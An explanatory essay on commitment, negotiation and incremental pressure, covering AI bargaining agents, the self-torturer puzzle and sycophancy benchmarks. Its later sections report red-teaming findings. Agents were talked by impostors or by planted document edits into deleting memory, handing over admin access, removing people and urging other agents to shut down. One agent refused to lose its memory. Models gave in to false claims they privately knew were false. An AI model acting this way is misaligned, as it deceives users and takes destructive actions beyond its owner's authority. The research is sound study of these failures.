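Companies already let agents negotiate supplier contracts and close deals, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees in December 2025. Each employee had a budget of $100. Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to trade and at what prices. The agents then bargained without consulting them again and made 186 deals, together worth just over $4,000.

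The company also ran three parallel markets in which no goods changed hands. In two of them, some people's agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and others on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice their disadvantage and rated their deals as equally fair.

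Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, but this had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. This may be partly because the instructions were private and an agent that intended to stand firm had no obvious way to prove it, though the experiment did not test this explanation. The market also provides little evidence about whether agents keep their word, because colleagues met to swap the goods themselves after the agents had finished.

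Agents selling to people have sometimes failed to hold a price. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), employees talked a Claude shopkeeper into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* persuaded an agent to give away its entire stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. A minimum price enforced by another program could have prevented such losses.

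Agents also make mistakes unrelated to resolve. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) describes a test by the payments company Visa in which shopping agents failed nearly half the time.

### Threats and deadlock

Being able to commit helps an agent make threats as well as resist them. In the surcharge example, the seller could extract the extra 60 only because it had bound itself to cancel the job otherwise. If neither side could commit, the buyer would refuse the surcharge and still get the job for 60.

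Commitments can also destroy a deal that would benefit both sides. The job is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the seller 10, so a deal gives them 90 to share. If the seller first commits to a price of 99, the buyer's best response is to accept and gain 1. If the buyer first commits to paying no more than 11, the seller gains only 1. Each side therefore has a reason to commit first. If they make these commitments at the same time, there is no deal, although any price between 10 and 100 would have left both better off.

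A rigid commitment can be costly even when nobody is making a threat. Suppose the buyer has paid 60 and the cost of materials then rises, so that delivery costs the seller 70 instead of 10. The seller now really does prefer to walk away with 40 unless the buyer adds at least 50. Adding 50 leaves the buyer 10 worse off than if it had never made the deal, but keeping its resolution to refuse every surcharge leaves it 60 worse off. A better resolution would allow for higher costs, but the buyer then needs a way to check them, or the seller will claim higher costs whenever it wants more money.

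Conditional compliance has a similar weakness, because an accidental breach can end cooperation permanently. In ContractSim, a caterer program meant to comply still broke the contract in 2.8% of games, and a conditionally compliant customer then never paid again. The parties can avoid this by agreeing in advance to make up a missed delivery the following production week or to deduct it from the next payment.

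## Being moved by small steps

A demand is harder to refuse when it arrives in parts, each too small to argue about. Suppose a manager wants an analyst to raise a sales forecast by 64%. She would refuse if he asked outright, so he asks her to raise it by 1%, then by another 1%, and so on. If she compares each figure only with the last one and accepts 1% as trivial, he reaches his target in fifty requests (1.01⁵⁰ ≈ 1.64). If she instead refuses to go more than 10% above her original figure, she agrees nine times and refuses the tenth.

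### The self-torturer

Warren Quinn gave the standard example in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (2012), the online edition of a chapter from his 1993 book *Morality and Action*. A man wears a medical device with 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may try out the settings and then earn $10,000 by turning the device up one setting. He can never turn it down again. He cannot feel any difference between neighboring settings, but at 1,000 he would be in so much pain that he would return all $10 million to be rid of the device. He therefore prefers each setting to the one before it, yet prefers 0 to 1,000, so his preferences form a cycle, like the job candidate's.

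Where the self-torturer ends up depends on what he compares the next setting with. In *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, Budolfson (2024) suggests a model in which each further $10,000 matters less to him while each further unit of pain matters the same. Suppose that at setting n his money is worth 30√n to him and his pain subtracts n from that. The best setting is then 225, with a net value of 225, while setting 1,000 has a net value of about −51. Suppose also that he can feel a difference only between settings at least 20 apart, and that he takes the money whenever he feels no difference.

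| He compares the next setting with | Stops at | Money | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current setting only | 1,000 | $10 million | −51 |
| The starting point | 900 | $9 million | 0 |
| Every setting he has passed | 235 | $2.35 million | 225 |
| A stopping point of 150, fixed in advance | 150 | $1.5 million | 217 |

If he compares each setting with the starting point, he won't end up worse off than he began, but he won't stop until the pain has cancelled out the whole benefit of the money. A stricter rule would be to refuse any setting that feels worse than setting 0. He would then stop at setting 19, with $190,000 and a net value of 112.

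If he compares the next setting with every setting he has passed, he refuses 236 because he can feel that it is worse for him than 216. Budolfson himself similarly advises continuing until one can tell that one has passed the best point, and then stopping. The comparison requires the agent to remember the earlier settings or be able to try them again.

### Why it can be rational to stop

At any stopping point, the man would still prefer the next setting, so it is not obvious why stopping is rational. One answer is that he should make a plan and keep to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman's concern with regret supports this answer. If a preference for the next setting is enough to make the man revise his plan, he will keep revising it until he regrets doing so.

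White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, objects that this cannot be the whole explanation. A man who goes all the way to 1,000 without ever making a plan has broken no plan, but he has still acted irrationally. White would judge him by the plans that would have been reasonable to adopt at the start, whether or not he adopted one. This approach suits an agent without lasting commitments, because the agent can work out those plans again each week, as long as it knows where it started.

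Andreou (2015), in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, argues that it is misleading to describe the man's mistake as ending up with something he likes less than what he started with. His preferences run in a circle, so whichever setting he chooses, he likes another one more. Her 2023 book *Choosing Well* adds that people also sort outcomes into categories, such as great, good and terrible. She holds that a series of choices is irrational if it foreseeably leaves the agent in a lower category than it could have reached. The man may therefore stop at any great setting, even though he prefers the next one. The requirement has to apply to the whole series because the categories have vague boundaries, and no single step clearly takes him from a great setting to a merely good one.

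Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, agrees that rationality can constrain a whole series of choices, but doubts that this case requires categories. The rule that kept the naive job candidate from planning to end up with A⁻ also excludes setting 1,000, because a setting with little pain and a lot of money beats both setting 1,000 and everything that setting 1,000 beats. With the numbers above, the rule allows only settings 216 to 254. Thoma adds that categories, like preferences, can misrepresent what the man cares about.

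Any exact stopping point can still seem arbitrary. White cites Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman's example of someone who plans to stop at 25 but changes her mind and stops at 26. It is hard to say what she did wrong. Their paper *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* treats a life without much pain as a vague goal that no single step defeats, like finishing the memo in their web-browsing example. Elson replies in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* that their case against standard decision theory fails if the puzzle is only a version of the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap.

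Budolfson sets out a defense of the standard theory. At some setting, another $10,000 becomes worth less than the extra pain, even if the man can't feel the difference, so he is wrong to prefer the next setting at every step. But Budolfson also describes a man who knows he is at the best setting and is allowed only one more step. It might seem reasonable for him to take the $10,000, and a similar case would challenge any exact stopping point.

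Exactly where the man stops may matter little. With the numbers above, any stop between 100 and 400 has a net value of at least 200, compared with a maximum of 225. It matters much more that he does not reconsider when he gets there, because the argument for taking one more step will be just as good after he takes that step.

### When consistency helps the persuader

Sticking to earlier choices can also make an agent easier to manipulate. In 1966, the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser reported two experiments on what they called the foot-in-the-door technique. In one, they asked housewives in California to let a team of men spend two hours in their homes listing household products. Of those who had answered a few questions about soap a few days earlier, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those the researchers had not contacted before.

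In the other experiment, the researchers asked people to put a large "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawns. Of those who had received no earlier request, 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had already agreed to display a small sign about safe driving. Nearly half agreed even when the earlier request was for a different task on a different subject, signing a petition about keeping California beautiful.

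Later studies found smaller effects. Beaman and colleagues reviewed fifteen years of research in 1983 and concluded that the effect was weak. Nearly half of the studies found no effect or an opposite effect. A 1999 review by Jerry Burger found that the effect depends on the circumstances and is stronger when people actually carry out the small request.

Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who agree to a small request may come to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things. This is consistency with a past concession, which differs from commitment to a standard. If the analyst refuses to go more than 10% above her original forecast, she has a standard, and her limit is the same after nine concessions as it was at the start. If she instead reasons that she accepted 1% last time and should be consistent, her limit rises with every request.

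A language-model agent's transcript may contain both its standard and its concessions. An agent that copies its past actions, as some did in the stock-trading tests, may treat each concession as a precedent.

### Models under repeated disagreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of the truth. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an experiment in which models reversed about 46% of their answers after the user asked "are you sure?", and their accuracy fell by 17% on average. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) cites another in which answers changed under pressure in 58% of samples. Not every change is a failure, because the first answer may have been wrong.

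*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models hold a correct position over a longer conversation. Another model played a user who sincerely held a false belief and answered each reply with a new argument, for up to 25 turns. The belief was a factual mistake in 100 conversations and a stereotype in another 100. The researchers counted a collapse only if the tested model stated the false belief as a general truth in its own voice. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which each model had collapsed.

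| Model | Facts: 5 turns | 10 turns | 25 turns | Stereotypes: 5 turns | 10 turns | 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 45 | 65 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 62 | 74 | 9 | 15 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 76 | 92 | 30 | 46 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 93 | 97 | 41 | 54 | 62 |

For each model, the figures for facts include two to eight conversations in which it did not give the correct position even at the start. In the rest, the model started with the correct position but did not reliably keep it. Tang and colleagues suggest that models resist stereotypes better because their training penalizes endorsing stereotypes but does not similarly teach them to defend a fact against a persistent user. Claude Sonnet 5 also played the user and judged the replies, so its own results may be biased. A human who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88.

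The rising totals do not prove that the pressure gradually wore the models down, because a model that runs a similar risk at each turn will also fail more often in longer conversations, as in the marshmallow test. On factual questions, GPT-5.6 Terra collapsed in 25% of conversations in the first five turns, and in 27% of the remaining ones in the next five. After that, the rate was between 11% and 17% for every five turns, although the conversations that remained may have been those in which the model could more easily hold its position. Tang and colleagues also found that partial concessions did not reliably predict a later collapse, and some models recovered after making them.

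Reasoning did not solve the problem. The reasoning version of Olmo 3, a small open model, collapsed about as often as the ordinary version on facts (88% against 90%) and more often on stereotypes (62% against 44%). When models collapsed, their visible reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights use weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but gave in on turn 12. In its reasoning, it described agreeing as a lie and planned a correction, but it left the correction out of its reply.

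Models' positions also weakened more often after emotional appeals (44%) than after plain disagreement (22%) or appeals to logic (20%). The simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have used emotional appeals when the model's position was already weakening. DeepSeek's collapse rate after five turns fell from 50% to 20% when a fixed script replaced the simulated user, which had adapted to the model's replies.

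Other experiments suggest that more turns of pressure do not always make models more sycophantic. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Spreading the pressure over several turns increased sycophancy on one set of questions and reduced it on the others. *Not One Belief* (2026) separated the effect of telling a model that it is wrong from the effect of stating a rival answer. For short factual questions, almost all of the effect came from the rival answer, so models may be picking up the user's words more than responding to disagreement.

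The users in these experiments pressed for a belief instead of asking for a series of slightly larger favors, so the results are better evidence about persistence than about small steps. Security researchers have also gotten some models past their safety training by escalating requests over a conversation.

### Agents that remember

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes small steps more directly. In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make AI agents fail. The agents had email accounts, control of their own computers, and memory files that lasted from one conversation to the next. The study looked for examples of failure and did not measure how often agents fail. It also gave outsiders access that the makers of the agents' software advise against.

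Ash, an agent running on the Kimi K2.5 model, named six researchers in a public post without their consent. One of them complained and rejected each remedy as insufficient. Ash apologized and offered to remove his name, then showed him the document, deleted the researchers' names from its memory files, and finally agreed to leave the server. It announced more than a dozen times that it would stop responding to people, but kept answering. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the agent confused making amends with obeying.

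Ash did refuse to delete its whole memory file, even when another agent argued that it should. When Ash's owner stepped in and said that the server belonged to Ash, it immediately decided to stay. Ash had judged most of the demands by whether they might satisfy the researcher, but it treated losing its memory as completely unacceptable.

Memory did not consistently protect the agents. Ash had said its record of the researchers was gone, but the current conversation still contained their names, and the researcher used this inconsistency to press for more. In another test, Ash grew suspicious of someone posing as its owner and refused to cooperate. The same person then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of its suspicion, and persuaded Ash to delete its memory files and hand over administrative access.

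A lasting memory can also preserve someone else's influence. Ash agreed to co-write a "constitution" for the server with an outsider and saved a link to the document in its memory. The outsider could still edit the document, and he later added harmful instructions. Ash refused about half of them at first, but it eventually complied with them all after he reworded the ones it had refused. It removed people from the server and tried to get other agents to shut down. The saved link worked like a commitment whose content another person could change.

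Some agents kept refusing. Ash would not forge the sender's address on an email, however the researcher described the exercise. An agent called Jarvis would not edit stored emails directly, though it was technically able to. In both cases, the agent objected to the type of action, so there was no smaller version of the request for it to grant first. But a limit fails if it covers only one way of asking. Jarvis refused to give out a Social Security number, then forwarded the whole email that contained it.

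### Fixed limits and fresh judgment

An agent that never changes its answer is safe from persistent users, but it also keeps its mistakes. Suppose that a share r of the answers that users dispute were right, and that users have the correct answer whenever the model is wrong. If the model accepts a share c of the correct objections and a share w of the mistaken ones, it ends up right in

r(1 − w) + (1 − r)c

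of cases. A model that never gives way is right in a share r of them, so listening helps only if (1 − r)c is greater than rw. If a model accepted every correct objection but also 65% of the mistaken ones, which was GPT-5.6 Terra's collapse rate on facts after 25 turns, listening would help only if fewer than 61% of its disputed answers had been right. If it accepted only 10% of the mistaken objections, listening would help up to 91%.

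It is therefore better for a model to commit to a standard for changing its mind than to a particular answer. It could reconsider when a user offers new evidence, but not when the user only repeats a claim or becomes upset. A test of this ability has to include both correct and mistaken objections. *FIGS* (2026) notes that the recent benchmark SycoBench-600 reports both how selectively models accept corrections and how often they give in. *FIGS* separates sympathy for a user from agreement with the user's claims, so it does not penalize a model for being kind while holding its position.

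Fixed limits on actions can also be wrong. In the self-torturer example, a plan to stop at 150 had a net value of 217. If the pain turned out to be half as bad as expected, the plan would be worth 292, but stopping at 900 would be best, with a value of 450. If the pain were twice as bad, the plan would be worth 67, while stopping at 56 would be worth 112. Budolfson doubts that anyone could choose a wise stopping point before living with the pain and the money, and thinks the man should be free to learn as he goes. But the man learns from his own experience, and an agent under pressure may get its new information from the person who wants it to move.

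The case for a fixed limit is stronger when a mistake would be hard to undo. In another test, someone who was not Ash's owner asked it to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for this, so it proposed resetting its whole email account and asked the person to confirm. The person agreed, and Ash wiped its local email setup, which its owner had to reinstall. The email was still on the provider's server. Ash had sought approval before taking a drastic step, but from the wrong person. A rule that only the owner can approve such actions would have prevented this, though it would also cause some delay when a request was harmless.

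Such a rule still depends on the agent recognizing its owner, and Ash mistook the impostor for its owner in a new channel. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's standing instructions so it can check the ID in every channel. They caution that this is only a partial remedy and is harder to apply when an agent works across several platforms.
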